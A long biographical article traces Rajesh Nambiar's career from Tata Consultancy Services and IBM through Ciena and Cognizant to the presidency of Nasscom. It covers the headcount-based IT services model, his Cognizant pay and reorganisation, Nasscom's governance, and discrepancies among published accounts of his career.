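# Rajesh Nambiar: from Indian IT services executive to Nasscom president

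## Who is Rajesh Nambiar, and how did he rise at Tata Consultancy Services and IBM?

Rajesh Nambiar is the president of Nasscom (the National Association of Software and Service Companies), the trade association and lobby of India's technology industry, founded in 1988. The president heads Nasscom's own organisation and is its main public voice. Nambiar took the post in October 2024, according to Nasscom's profile of him, *Rajesh Nambiar*. He still held it on 30 September 2026, when Rediff's *Nasscom President Highlights AI's Transformative Role In India's BPM Sector* (2026) reported his remarks on business process management (BPM), which means running a client's routine operations, such as payroll or customer support, under contract.

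Before that he worked for four companies over more than three decades: Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), part of India's Tata conglomerate; IBM; Ciena, an American maker of networking equipment; and Cognizant, an American firm with most of its staff in India. All but Ciena sell IT services on a large scale.

Most public information about his first thirty years in the industry comes from short biographies that his employers wrote and a few interviews he gave while at IBM. The biographies give the same outline of his career but differ on several dates and one large number.

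### How an IT services firm earns its money

IT services firms build, run and maintain software and computer systems for clients under contract. A bank that needs a new payments system, or needs someone to keep the old one running, can pay one of these firms instead of hiring its own programmers. The two basic ways of charging are a rate for every hour or day that each person works and a fixed price for the whole job. With a fixed price, the firm has to guess in advance how many people it will need and for how long.

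Either way, wages are the main cost, and income is roughly the number of employees multiplied by the share of their time the firm can bill and the rate the client pays. The billable share can't go above 100 percent and competition holds down rates, so a firm that wanted to grow quickly mostly had to hire. The Indian firms could do this profitably because an engineer in Bangalore cost far less than one in New Jersey. This wage gap let them undercut American suppliers and still keep a good margin, which the industry calls labour arbitrage.

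Company figures show how tight the link was. The Internet Governance Forum biography of S. Ramadorai, then chief executive of TCS, gives the company $5.7 billion in revenue and more than 111,000 staff by 2007, or about $51,000 a head. In Cognizant's *Definitive Proxy Statement* of April 2022, the document a US-listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, the board reported that 2021 revenue had grown 11 percent to $18.5 billion. Cognizant had added 41,000 people that year, for a total above 330,000. That is about 14 percent more staff, and about $56,000 a head. These are two different companies, so the comparison is rough. Still, fourteen years apart, each employee brought in nearly the same number of dollars, and American inflation over the period was larger than the difference. (The premise of Nambiar (2026), in *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, is that the link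 between revenue and headcount is now weakening.)

Global delivery means splitting a client's work among centres in several countries according to skill, cost and language. It is more complicated than labour arbitrage alone, which would send all the work to the cheapest place. Some people work at the client's site to find out what the client wants and to be there when the system fails. Nambiar describes such postings, which are often for a limited period, as "moving expertise to where a problem needs solving". Everyone else works from wherever the firm has the right people. In *Of values for IBMers by IBMers*, a People Matters interview from his IBM years, he gave the example of an American retailer with a supply-chain problem. A supply-chain expert from Britain and a retail expert in India would work on it with a team at the client's site.

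### A statistician at Tata

Nambiar trained in statistics. Nasscom and Cognizant list a master's degree from the Indian Statistical Institute, which Cognizant places in Kolkata. CIO Insider's *Cognizant Ropes in Rajesh Nambiar as India Head* (2020) adds that he specialised in applied statistics and data analysis. By 2016 he had also completed Harvard Business School's Advanced Management Program, a course for senior executives that does not lead to a degree. His profiles omit his first degree and list no engineering degree or MBA, both of which are common at the top of the Indian IT industry.

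He joined TCS after his master's and stayed for 17 or 18 years, so he started in about 1988 or 1989. There is very little reporting from the time. The available descriptions of his work there date from November 2006 or later, after he had left, and most come from organisations with a reason to present him well.

They also give little detail. Siliconindia's *Delivering for IBM* (2006) credited him with experience in both sales and delivery, meaning he had won contracts and run the work that followed. According to CIO Insider, he was head of TCS's operations in the eastern United States when he left. American Kahani's *Rajesh Nambiar Named President of Digital Business & Technology at Cognizant* calls the job "Regional Head in the East Coast". None of these accounts names a client, gives the region's revenue or number of staff, or says when he was appointed.

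The American business around Nambiar is better documented. In March 2006, months before he left, Consulting Magazine's *TCS America President Prods His People to Look Upward* (2006) reported that TCS America had about 500 local hires, or 5 percent of its workforce. That implies a total of some 10,000 people, about 9,500 of them from elsewhere, presumably mostly India. TCS wanted to double the local hires to 1,000 by the end of the year. The company as a whole had recruited nearly 1,000 professionals every month in 2005. So the head of an American region sold work to American companies and relied on a large workforce from abroad to do it, partly on the client's premises and partly overseas. Whatever his exact duties, Nambiar would have learned the headcount model from the client's side.

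### Global Delivery at IBM India

IBM announced on 7 November 2006 that Nambiar would be vice president and general manager of Global Delivery at IBM India, based in Bangalore (Oneindia, *Rajesh Nambiar appointed VP, GM for IBM India*, 2006). IBM India then had 43,000 employees. He replaced Mats Agervi, who moved to IBM's Nordic business.

The operation he took over was already growing fast. eWeek's *IBM Flourishes in India* traces much of that growth to two deals in the spring of 2004. In March, IBM agreed to take over the IT services of Bharti, an Indian telephone company, and in April it bought Daksh eServices, a BPM firm near Delhi. When Nambiar arrived, IBM was also planning a new site in Chennai for about 3,000 people, according to Siliconindia. His job, according to IBM's release, was to refine the company's "globally integrated delivery framework", attend to client satisfaction and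 develop talent in India.

By April 2008, IBM had 73,000 employees in India, more than in any other country except the United States. This was a net increase of 30,000 in about seventeen months. In a Business Standard article that month about IBM's Indian business, Nambiar said the company stood out for its combination of industry expertise, consulting, research, software and globally integrated delivery. He called this "far different from the traditional labour arbitrage approach" of Indian firms that sold only services. The largest of those firms was TCS, which he had left eighteen months earlier.

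The Bharti contract supports Nambiar's claim of a difference. Part of IBM's income from it depended on how many subscribers Bharti gained, and Bharti's subscriber base had grown tenfold since the deal, so IBM could earn more without adding staff in proportion. But IBM also added 30,000 Indian employees in a year and a half, so Indian wages mattered too, and Nambiar did not deny this when he explained how IBM decided where to send its work.

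### The 2007 interview: where the work goes

The journalist Bibhu Ranjan Mishra interviewed Nambiar in August 2007 for *'We want to double revenue from EMs by 2010'* ("EMs" are emerging markets). Mishra introduced him as the first Indian on the Core Technology Team of IBM's chairman, Sam Palmisano, and described the team as a think tank that made all of IBM's technology decisions.

Nambiar said IBM put its delivery centres in places that had the right skills, made economic sense (meaning cost arbitrage) and offered the "right political and business environment". He added that winning a contract just to profit from cheaper labour was no longer enough.

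For application services (writing, adapting and maintaining the software a business runs on), IBM grouped its centres into three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries Nambiar named |
|---|---|
| China | China, Vietnam, the Philippines |
| India | India, Egypt, Romania |
| Latin America | Brazil, Argentina |

The map isn't purely geographical, since Egypt and Romania came under India.

Each time IBM won a client, it had to decide how to divide the work among its centres. Nambiar told Mishra that this depended on what each centre was capable of and whether it had enough of the right people. Language was sometimes the deciding factor. IBM did a lot of its work for France in Vietnam, a former French colony, because it could find French speakers there more easily. Several of the other countries might have served as well on cost alone, so the example shows how global delivery goes beyond labour arbitrage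 by also matching centres to the needs of particular clients.

In a later, undated interview with People Matters, *Lowering the center of gravity to understand customer challenges*, Nambiar repeated the rule that IBM did the work where the best skills were available, at the right time and the right cost. He also mentioned cost in his other conversation with the magazine, where he spoke of getting clients the best talent in the world "at the best price".

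### Absorbing the new staff

The conversation with the retailer example is also undated, but in it Nambiar credits IBM with 4,186 patents in the previous year, which suggests it took place in 2009. By then he described the delivery model as eight connected centres, which matches the number of countries he had named to Mishra, although he did not list the countries again.

When People Matters asked him about the hardest part of managing people, he said that integrating new staff into the organisation was "often the biggest challenge". This meant getting them to understand its culture, values and way of working, and he said that IBM put a lot of effort into it from the day a person joined. He granted that recruitment could also be a problem in a company growing at that rate, but thought it manageable in some countries. He also named finding and keeping good leaders as a challenge, and spoke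 well of mentoring and "stretch assignments", tasks somewhat beyond an employee's current level.

This follows from the way global delivery works. People in three countries who share one client's project need to work the same way, and someone who joined last month doesn't yet know how. Nambiar argued that new ideas help a client, but following the process lets a firm repeat them at the same quality for all its clients. He also intended to try what he called the factory model of delivery, but didn't explain the term. In the industry, it usually means standardising repetitive software work so that a team can do it in volume.

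The interview is weak evidence of how well IBM did any of this. Nambiar was a senior manager speaking to a human-resources magazine about his own employer. He said that IBM had put its model in place "way ahead of competition" and cited a favourable report by the research firm Gartner, but he gave no figures for how many people left or how long new staff took to become useful.

### From Singapore to the worldwide business

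His later IBM posts are harder to date. At some point after the Global Delivery job, he became managing partner for Global Business Services, IBM's consulting arm, in Southeast Asia. He worked from Singapore and led consulting and application services in six countries. By 2016 he was general manager and managing partner of IBM Services Integration, dividing his time between Singapore and Bangalore. He was responsible for designing and delivering the work of IBM's services business, and for building skills and staff at its Client Innovation Centres in India, China and the Philippines. He also sat on the board of governors of the IBM Academy of Technology and, for several years, on Nasscom's governing body, the Executive Council.

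Nambiar's last post at IBM was his largest. When Cognizant (2020) announced his hiring, it described him as the former general manager and global leader of IBM's Application Services Business, with oversight of $8 billion in global "P&L" (profit and loss). He had also been a director of IBM India. The $8 billion is well above the $5.7 billion that all of TCS was earning soon after he left. He can't have held the job for much more than three years, since he was still in Services Integration in 2016 and had left IBM by mid-2019.

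### Where the accounts disagree

Ciena, which hired Nambiar after IBM, and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF), a business group, have also published accounts of his career. The accounts differ as follows.

| Account | Years at TCS | Time at IBM | The 90,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siliconindia, 2006 | 17 | – | – |
| Ciena, on hiring him | "nearly twenty", at Tata Group | more than 13 years | – |
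| Cognizant, 2020 release | 18 | more than a dozen years | – |
| CIO Insider, 2020 | 17 | 2006 to 2018 | – |
| American Kahani, 2021 | over 18 | – | as Global Delivery Leader |
| Cognizant, 2022 filing | over 18 | – | – |
| USISPF | over 18 | – | as Global Delivery Leader |
| Nasscom | 18 | – | "across Asia-Pacific" |

The sources differ only slightly on how long Nambiar worked at TCS. A tenure of seventeen and a half years could be reported as either 17 or 18, though not as Ciena's "over 18". Siliconindia's figure deserves some weight because it dates from closest to the event. Ciena also says he spent the whole period on the eastern United States, while CIO Insider places him there only at the end.

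American Kahani and USISPF both attach the figure of 90,000 staff to Global Delivery rather than to the $8 billion business. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably drew on the same company biography and count as one source. Nasscom mentions the $8 billion and the 90,000 in the same sentence and places the staff in Asia-Pacific. That could describe Global Delivery, although the 2007 network also included Egypt, Romania and Latin America. It would fit Services Integration, with its centres in India, China and the Philippines, at least as well.

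The team sizes don't show which post the 90,000 figure belongs to. IBM had 73,000 staff in all of India in April 2008, so a delivery team of 90,000 would have needed either further growth or people in other countries, and both are plausible. But IBM's *Shai Joshi*, a short biography of another executive, gives more than 80,000 practitioners for the company's worldwide cloud application services, so a unit of that kind could evidently reach such a size too. Global Delivery is still the most likely answer, since it is the only post that any account explicitly links to the number.

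CIO Insider dates his departure from IBM to 2018. He had certainly left by 24 July 2019, when *Cienaはインドの新しいリーダーシップの下で成長を加速することを望んでいます* (2019), an article with a Japanese headline, called him the recently appointed head of Ciena's Indian business and credited him with 13 years at IBM. If he joined IBM when it announced his appointment in November 2006, Ciena's figure of "more than 13" years is too high, because only twelve years and eight months had passed by July 2019. On the same assumption, Cognizant's "more than a dozen years" is possible and implies that he left no earlier than November 2018. He therefore left IBM in roughly the eight months before that article, for a company that sold network equipment and had created a new post for him.

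## What did he do at Ciena India and Cognizant?

Nambiar's next employer, Ciena, makes equipment that telephone companies attach to fibre-optic cables, which carry most of a phone's data beyond the nearest mast. Ciena's machines turn the data into light and help determine how much one fibre can carry. An equipment maker doesn't earn more just by having more engineers to bill, so the headcount model of his first thirty years did not apply. He stayed for a shorter time than at any of his other employers. In *Cognizant appoints Rajesh Nambiar as India head*, Rao (2020) reported in October 2020 that he had been in charge for over a year and a half, so he had started by about April 2019.

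### A new post at Ciena

Ciena had been in India for more than 15 years when it created the job of chairman and president of its Indian business. Nambiar worked from a recently expanded campus in Gurgaon, near Delhi. He was to lead work with local customers and partners, represent the company to government and industry associations, and run a growing staff. Ciena listed Airtel, BSNL, GCX, Jio and Sify Technologies as its Indian customers. Airtel and Jio were two of the country's three big mobile operators. Airtel belongs to Bharti, whose IT services IBM had taken over in 2004.

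His public remarks in the job were mostly about mobile data. In *Cienaはインドの新しいリーダーシップの下で成長を加速することを望んでいます*, he said that wireless broadband subscribers had more than doubled in two years, which he attributed to cheap smartphones and falling tariffs. Each subscriber was also using more data, and Ciena's Ryan Perera cited an Ericsson forecast that monthly use per Indian smartphone would rise from 6.8 gigabytes in 2018 to 15 by 2024. That traffic has to travel over fibre, so operators would need more of Ciena's products.

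The July 2019 article gave two further reasons for optimism. India was planning to auction 5G spectrum, and the government had not yet included Chinese makers such as Huawei in its list of suppliers for 5G trials. Nambiar was already planning to add staff in every part of the business. It is hard to judge how well he did. Ciena had announced its partnerships with Airtel and Jio earlier in 2019, probably too soon for him to take much credit, and neither the announcement nor the article gives sales or staff numbers for India.

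### The India post at Cognizant

On 27 October 2020, Cognizant announced that Nambiar would become chairman and managing director of Cognizant India on 9 November. He would also join chief executive Brian Humphries's Executive Committee of senior managers. The India post had been empty since 17 July, when Ramkumar Ramamoorthy left after 23 years at the company, the last ten months in that post.

Humphries told employees that Ramamoorthy had "decided to retire", according to The Week's *Cognizant India CMD Ramkumar Ramamoorthy to step down* (2020). The News Minute's *Cognizant appoints Rajesh Nambiar as Chairman and Managing Director of India operations* used the word "resigned". Ramamoorthy wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to go back to education, skilling and mentoring entrepreneurs. Rao, who quoted the post, counted more than a dozen senior departures since Humphries took over in April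 2019.

Humphries described Nambiar's job as a "repositioned and elevated role". It was elevated in that Ramamoorthy had reported to the Executive Committee, according to Onmanorama (2019), whereas Nambiar sat on it. It is less clear how the role was repositioned. Ramamoorthy had come up through marketing, communications and public affairs, so dealing with outsiders can't have been new to the job.

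According to Cognizant's announcement, Nambiar's job from the start included dealing with government agencies, chambers of commerce, universities, the media and policy-making bodies, "including NASSCOM", on whose Executive Council he had sat while at IBM. He would also represent nearly 200,000 Indian employees on Cognizant's Executive Committee. The announcement listed no clients or delivery centres for him to run.

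In April 2021, Cognizant launched Operation C3 ("Cognizant Combats COVID-19") to support its employees in India, their dependents and their communities. This is the clearest piece of work in the India post that Cognizant credited to Nambiar by name. In a note to staff, reproduced in DT Next's *India Chairman Rajesh Nambiar replaces Cognizant EVP Malcolm Frank*, Humphries praised Nambiar's "outstanding job of developing and leading" the operation. By June, Nambiar also chaired Cognizant's charitable foundations in the United States and India, American Kahani reported.

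### Thirteen months as an executive officer

Humphries wrote his note when Nambiar was promoted. On 28 May 2021, Malcolm Frank, president of Digital Business and Technology, told Cognizant that he would retire on 1 September. Nambiar succeeded him on 4 June and remained India chairman, according to People Matters' *Cognizant India Chairman elevated as President, Digital Business and Technology* (2021).

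DB&T was a practice, the part of an IT services firm that decides what to offer clients and develops the expertise for it. A separate delivery organisation supplies the people who do the work. Cognizant had formed DB&T only that January by combining two older practices. Its areas included consulting, cloud computing, AI, infrastructure and updating old software, according to CRN's *Top Cognizant Exec Stepping Down*. Cognizant did not publish the unit's revenue. Humphries wrote that having the unit's head in India would bring "better DB&T alignment with Delivery".

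The promotion made Nambiar an executive officer. Under US securities law, these are the few senior managers in charge of a listed company's policy or main units. Cognizant had to name him in its filings and publish his pay. In its April 2022 proxy statement, it told shareholders that he was responsible for technology strategy, partnerships and expertise in a unit that "runs all of the IT services for Cognizant".

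| | Target for a full year | Reported for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | about $600,000 | $519,269 |
| Annual bonus | about $600,000 | $643,406 |
| Shares | $2,000,000 | $5,181,630 |
| Sign-on cash and other items | – | $493,951 |
| Total | about $3.2 million | $6,838,256 |

The reported total was the second highest among Cognizant's executive officers, after Humphries's $19.7 million, but it overstates what he earned in a normal year. It includes $2.25 million in shares that Cognizant promised him when he joined but did not grant until February 2021, and about $364,000 in cash to make up for delayed share grants. American rules also count shares at their full value on the day of the grant, even if the executive has to wait up to three years to receive them. The salary, bonus, cash payments and shares he received for 2021 come to about $3 million.

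His bonus also allows a rough estimate of how DB&T did. Executives whose bonus depended only on company-wide results got 166 percent of their target. Nambiar got 124 percent, or 119 percent if his base salary includes Cognizant's contributions to his provident fund, a compulsory Indian savings scheme. About 42 percent of his target bonus covered the months before the promotion and depended on the company-wide score. Of the remaining 58 percent, two fifths depended on the company-wide score and three fifths on DB&T's own revenue growth and profit. The company-wide parts account for about 108 percentage points of his payout, which leaves 11 to 16 points from the DB&T part, worth 35 at target. So DB&T's own score was roughly 30 to 45 percent of target.

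That is a poor score in a year when the company as a whole did well. The unit may still have grown, since the target was for growth. Frank had also been in charge for the first five months of the year.

Nambiar also had to answer for the number of people leaving. In the second quarter of 2021, employees were quitting at an annual rate of 31 percent, and Business Standard's *Half the 100,000 lateral hiring we planned has been done* put the question to him the day after the results. ("Lateral" hires are people with experience, as opposed to new graduates.)

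### July 2022: the unit disappears

On 29 June 2022, Cognizant decided to end Nambiar's DB&T presidency from 6 July, according to its *Current Report* (2022), a filing that US-listed companies make when something important changes. He was therefore no longer an executive officer, but he remained an executive vice president and head of Cognizant India. The company would set his pay in line with that of officers below executive-officer rank.

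According to the filing, the change resulted from a reorganisation. Cognizant merged DB&T and a sister practice, Digital Business Operations, with the delivery organisations that carried out their work to form four new practices. Cognizant (2022) named Andy Stafford, Anna Elango, Rob Vatter and Ganesh Ayyar as their leaders. So Nambiar's job no longer existed and he got none of the four that replaced it, but he kept his seat on the Executive Committee.

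In the same announcement, Cognizant wrote that Nambiar "had been assisting as lead for DB&T" and would now "re-assume" the India role, "the role for which he was hired". Earlier descriptions of the DB&T job were different:

| Date | Source | Description of the DB&T job |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Company filing, in People Matters | "has been appointed President" |
| June 2021 | Humphries's note to staff, in DT Next | "critical and expansive role" |
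| April 2022 | Proxy statement, Cognizant | "promotion in June 2021" |
| July 2022 | Announcement, Cognizant | "had been assisting as lead" |

The first three describe a full appointment and don't suggest that he was a caretaker. The third dates from only nine weeks before Cognizant decided to end the presidency. "Assisting as lead" is hard to reconcile with all three and understates the job he had held. "Re-assume" is also odd, because he had been India chairman throughout. However, the proxy statement leaves "managing director" out of his Indian title, so he may have been resuming that role.

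Some evidence supports the company's version. Humphries had written in June 2021 about bringing DB&T closer to delivery, and the 2022 merger did that. Shinde (2022), in *Rajesh Nambiar loses 'executive' role at Cognizant, to remain India head*, wrote that the changes would shrink Nambiar's portfolio, but also printed a statement in which Humphries thanked him for overseeing DB&T during a year of preparation for the company's new structure. Company officials pointed out to her that Nambiar now reported directly to Humphries, but Humphries himself said Nambiar would "continue" to do so, which means the reporting line was not a new benefit.

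A few weeks later, in *How Cognizant's Rajesh Nambiar sees demand going up, attrition coming down*, Shinde asked Nambiar whether his role had been reduced. Nambiar did not dispute that he had lost responsibilities. He replied that he had joined as head of India, that Cognizant had then spent a year trying out the combination of its units, and that "my role was to enable this model".

His account is consistent with a full appointment in 2021, since a company can promote someone to run a unit and later dissolve that unit. The filings show the promotion, its end, the change in the basis of his pay and the reorganisation, but not when Cognizant decided on the merger or whether Nambiar knew in June 2021 that the job would be short.

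### Running the India post, 2022 to 2024

The Indian workforce had grown a great deal in the meantime. In May 2022, when Nambiar still held both jobs, Deccan Chronicle's *Pandemic accelerated global digitization* put it at more than 240,000 people in twelve locations, out of some 340,000 worldwide. In *Our new mantra is to bring back growth*, he told Shinde (2023) that it was about 250,000 to 260,000, and later profiles of him use the higher number. Most of the growth since 2020 therefore came before he returned to the India post full time, and was part of a company-wide hiring drive.

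Nambiar told the Deccan Chronicle that at least once a month he talked, without an agenda, with 15 to 20 employees whom Cognizant picked at random from volunteers. He used these meetings partly to find good problem solvers. Monthly meetings would reach at most 240 people a year, or one in a thousand of the Indian staff, so he also relied on online town halls and a podcast. He said Cognizant was recruiting several thousand new graduates from India's smaller cities, and he expected remote work to spread the industry's growth beyond the big ones.

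In the July 2022 interview, Shinde told Nambiar that attrition had reached a record. Nambiar called it an industry-wide problem and said he preferred to talk about retention, citing 33,000 people who had been promoted in the past twelve months. Cognizant had also raised its annual hiring target from 33,000 the year before to 50,000.

In February 2023 he told Shinde that the company had hired 50,000 new graduates and that attrition had fallen for four quarters in a row. The attrition claim can't be right on the measure she had used in July, because attrition on that measure hit a record in the second quarter of 2022 and so could have fallen in only two quarters by the end of the year. Attrition probably did fall. He credited internal promotions and the company's spending on pay and training, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall was his doing.

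Humphries, who had hired Nambiar, had left by then. In January 2023 Ravi Kumar S, whom Cognizant had recruited to run its Americas business, became chief executive instead (Cognizant, 2023). Cognizant had been losing market share to rivals, and Nambiar told the Indian press that Kumar planned to make the company an employer of choice, win large contracts and tighten its operations. Kumar also planned to meet 100 clients in his first 100 days. Much of Nambiar's public work in these years consisted of explaining forecasts and strategies that the chief executive had set.

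He also represented Cognizant to governments and business groups. A week after the 2022 reorganisation, Cognizant reported on its website that he had joined the board of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum. He was already on the global board of the US-India Business Council.

On 21 August 2024, Cognizant (2024) announced that Nambiar would leave at the end of September to become president of Nasscom. His successor was Rajesh Varrier, a former head of global services at Infosys, a large Indian IT services firm. Varrier joined on 2 September as global head of operations, responsible for workforce planning and delivery quality. Cognizant had not listed either among Nambiar's duties in 2020. Varrier became chairman and managing director of Cognizant India on 1 October.

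## How did he become Nasscom's chairperson and then its president?

Nambiar had been Nasscom's chairperson for almost a year when Cognizant announced in August 2024 that he was leaving for the association. The chairperson is a senior executive of a member company who also heads the Executive Council, while the president runs Nasscom's own organisation.

### How Nasscom is run

Nasscom has more than 3,000 member companies, from startups to multinationals. They include software makers, IT services firms, engineering firms and global capability centres (GCCs), offices that foreign companies set up in India to do their own technology work. According to IIM Calcutta, a business school, the members account for 90 percent of the industry's revenue.

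Some of these companies have conflicting interests. A GCC does work for its parent company that an IT services firm would like to do under contract, and both need the same engineers. In its guide to the 2023 council elections, Nasscom describes the Executive Council as a "Coalition of Competitors". The council meets five times a year to oversee the association's strategy and priorities.

The council has 33 seats. Members elect 20 people every two years, including two from small Indian companies with revenue below 250 crore rupees (about $30 million). Nasscom nominates another eight, five of them heads of its specialist councils and three from emerging sectors. Four past chairpersons and the president hold the rest.

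Larger companies get more votes, but not in proportion to their size. A company with revenue of 2 to 5 crore rupees has a voting weight of one, and a company above 500 crore (about $60 million) has a weight of six. Cognizant, with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, therefore has the same weight as a firm with revenue of $61 million. Each member can nominate only one candidate, who should be the head of the company or, in exceptional cases, the next in line.

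The elected council members choose the chairperson and vice chairperson from among themselves. The guide is less clear about the president's position and doesn't give a term length or a rule about outside work.

| | Chairperson | President |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Senior executive of a member company | Head of Nasscom's own organisation |
| How chosen | Elected council members vote | A search committee recommended Nambiar |
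| Term | One year, or as the council decides | Not in the guide; Ghosh served more than six years |
| Council seat | As a company's representative | Comes with the office |

The president serves some kind of term, since Tech Observer's *Former Intel South Asia boss Debjani Ghosh succeeds R Chandrashekhar at NASSCOM* (2018) reported that Debjani Ghosh took over when her predecessor completed his. The job also looks full-time, since Nambiar gave up his post at Cognizant for it, but Ghosh held at least one outside role while she was president, as a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

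In practice, the president has more contact with government than the chairperson. Under the guide's code of conduct, staff lead Nasscom's dealings with government, and only authorised people may speak for Nasscom on industry policy.

### From council member to chairperson

Nambiar was already serving his fourth term on the council when he stood in the March 2023 election, according to his entry in Nasscom's *Candidates for General and Open Category*. That term began in 2021, when he was at Cognizant, and at least some of the earlier ones date from his years at IBM. His fifth term therefore began when the new council took office in April 2023.

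Nasscom asked candidates not to campaign, so a statement of up to 150 words was their main appeal to voters. In previous elections, about 70 people had stood for the 18 general seats. Nambiar's statement argued for a wider range of skills, backgrounds and ideas, and called this diversity "a potent source of innovation". He also wanted Nasscom to help close the skills gap and to pay more attention to startups, small firms, software products and the domestic market. None of these was Cognizant's main business, although small firms could vote in the election.

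On 25 April 2023, Nasscom (2023) announced that the council had elected Nambiar vice chairperson. Anant Maheshwari, president of Microsoft India, became chairperson for 2023–24. Vice chairpersons usually become chairperson, as Maheshwari had and as Pravin Rao of Infosys had in 2020 (Nasscom, 2020), so Nambiar could expect to succeed Maheshwari in about April 2024.

Nambiar waited only four months to become chairperson. Maheshwari left Microsoft India and by September was running a group of Honeywell's businesses in high-growth regions, according to DT Next's *Cognizant veteran Rajesh Nambiar appointed as Nasscom Chairperson*. Under Nasscom's rules, a council member who stops representing a member company loses the seat at once. The company can propose a replacement, but the council chooses its own chairperson. Nasscom (2023) did not cite this rule in its announcement of 4 September, but it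 called Maheshwari the "former" president of Microsoft India, and the rule would explain the timing.

The announcement listed four priorities for the new leadership:

- faster adoption of emerging technologies and "deep tech", meaning products that depend on new science or engineering;
- training that keeps up with changing jobs;
- integrated solutions for whole industries;
- a diverse and inclusive workplace.

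Ghosh, as president, shared these priorities, so they are little evidence of what Nambiar alone wanted. The April list had given more weight to the domestic market and to government incentives for digitalisation.

He was chairperson for nine days short of a year, until 26 August 2024, about four months after Maheshwari's term would have ended. The rules allowed him to stay on because the council can re-elect a chairperson or set a different term.

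### The search for a new president

Nasscom announced on 21 August 2024 that Nambiar would succeed Ghosh. It called him "president designate", a title for someone chosen but not yet in office. Electronics Buzz's *Rajesh Nambiar Appointed as nasscom President Designate* carries the text, which names five members of the search committee:

- Keshav Murugesh, who led it, was chief executive of the outsourcing firm WNS and a past chairperson of Nasscom.
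- Harish Mehta was one of Nasscom's founders.
- Som Mittal was a former president.
- Krishnakumar Natarajan was the fourth member.
- Sindhu Gangadharan headed SAP Labs India and was Nasscom's vice chairperson.

Nambiar is not on the list, but two trade publications reported that he had been on the committee. Elets News Network's *Nambiar Steps Down as CMD of Cognizant, Likely to Head Nasscom* (2024) reported that he stepped aside when he became the leading candidate. TradeFlock's *The New Faces Steering Nasscom and Cognizant* reported that the committee asked him to submit his name. Elets also named another candidate, Nivruti Rai, who ran Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency.

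Neither publication is a strong source. Elets attributed its story to unnamed media reports and TradeFlock gave no source, so both may go back to the same original. Their story is compatible with Nasscom's list, which could show the committee after he left. It is also plausible, because a sitting chairperson would be an obvious choice for such a committee. But neither account gives the date he withdrew, which matters because a member who leaves before the committee discusses candidates has much less of an advantage than one who has helped set the criteria or assess rivals.

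Nasscom did not mention a withdrawal in its announcement. It presented the committee as part of an effort to give the association proper "structures, systems and processes". Murugesh explained the choice in general terms, saying the committee had wanted an "India evangelist" who could speed up the industry's digital transformation. He did not say how many people it had considered.

Choosing Nambiar also left the chair vacant, and Gangadharan filled it on 26 August, as SAP (2024) reported. She was already next in line, so his appointment mainly affected when she became chairperson. No account suggests that this influenced the committee. Still, at least one member had a stake in the result, because choosing an outside candidate such as Rai would not have vacated the chair.

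### October or November?

The published dates for the handover do not match. Shinde's *Rajesh Nambiar appointed nasscom president-designate, succeeds Ghosh* and Nasscom's own text both say Ghosh's term was to end in November 2024, and a Stackforce profile of her also gives November. But Nasscom dates Nambiar's presidency from October. *Mr. Rajesh Nambiar*, from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), also gives October, but DSCI is a Nasscom affiliate and uses the same wording, so it adds no independent support.

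He left Cognizant at the end of September, which fits the October date. He was certainly using the title by 19 November, when *Resilience is the Defining Edge of India's Tech Sector* (Baruah, 2024) reported his speech at the Bengaluru Tech Summit.

Nambiar probably joined Nasscom's staff in October and worked alongside Ghosh until her term ended, with Nasscom later counting his presidency from the day he arrived. She may instead have handed over early. Either way, the change took place between 1 October and 19 November, and Nasscom dates it to October.

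### The three-point agenda

Nambiar set out his priorities on the day of the announcement, and Nasscom's profile of him repeats them as a three-point agenda. He wants to make talent India's greatest competitive advantage, drive growth, and increase investment in research and development and intellectual property.

IP here means software, designs and inventions that a company owns. A company that owns a program can sell it to more customers at little extra cost, unlike one that bills for its engineers' time. The first point treats people as India's main strength, while the third would make revenue depend less on how many people a company employs. The two are compatible if "talent" comes to mean skill rather than numbers.

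The agenda contains no targets, but in April 2023 Nasscom was already aiming for an industry worth $500 billion by 2030. Nambiar put the industry's revenue at $254 billion when Ethiraj interviewed him in *India's Tech Future* soon after the American election of November 2024. Reaching $500 billion from there in about six years would take growth of roughly 12 percent a year. Tech Observer had put the industry at $167 billion when Ghosh took office in 2018, so if the two figures cover the same businesses, it grew by about 7 percent a year under her. Shinde noted that Nambiar was taking over in one of the industry's hardest periods, with technology changing quickly and clients around the world spending less.

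Ghosh also had a three-point agenda, which Storyboard18 lists as developing and retraining talent, strengthening the culture of innovation, and working with foreign governments to open up opportunities for Indian IT. Both put talent first, and opening up foreign markets is one way to grow. The clearest change is from a culture of innovation in general to spending on research and owning the results. Diversity, which was central to Nambiar's 2023 election statement and one of the four priorities that September, is not among his three points.

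### A president from a member company

Ghosh was Nasscom's fifth president, according to the Indian School of Business profile *Debjani Ghosh*, so Nambiar is the sixth. Some earlier presidents came from outside the industry. Kiran Karnik had been a broadcasting executive, and R. Chandrashekhar, whom Ghosh succeeded, had been a senior civil servant.

Nambiar was not the first president to come from a member company. Ghosh had run Intel's business in South Asia and, as Scroll.in reported, had also sat on the Executive Council. She had already left Intel when Nasscom chose her, whereas Nambiar was still running Cognizant's Indian operation and was Nasscom's chairperson.

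This background is useful because he has sold and run IT services contracts, so he knows how firms price their work and what happens to them when clients cut spending. At Cognizant he also dealt with government agencies and universities for four years. A former civil servant would know the ministries better but would have to learn the business from Nasscom's members, the largest of which have the most people available to explain it.

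The drawback is that he may see the industry from the viewpoint of a large IT services firm. Nasscom has to decide which problems to take to the government first, and a small software company selling in India has different problems from a firm with most of its clients in America. The interview with Ethiraj offers a little evidence against such a bias, because Nambiar counted the double-digit growth of GCCs among his reasons for optimism, although these centres can take work away from firms like Cognizant.

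Presidents from other backgrounds also raise questions about independence. A president who used to be a civil servant lobbies former colleagues, and Ghosh held a post at a government think tank while she represented companies to the government. All presidents work with a council made up mostly of company executives, and the association bases its membership fees on company revenue.

Nasscom's code of conduct requires the association to represent the industry as a whole, not individual companies. Leaders and employees must report possible conflicts of interest to the president before they act, but the code does not specify whom the president should tell. This omission is relevant to Nambiar because Cognizant had paid him largely in shares, and Nasscom's announcement did not say whether he would keep any.

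## What has he argued for as Nasscom president?

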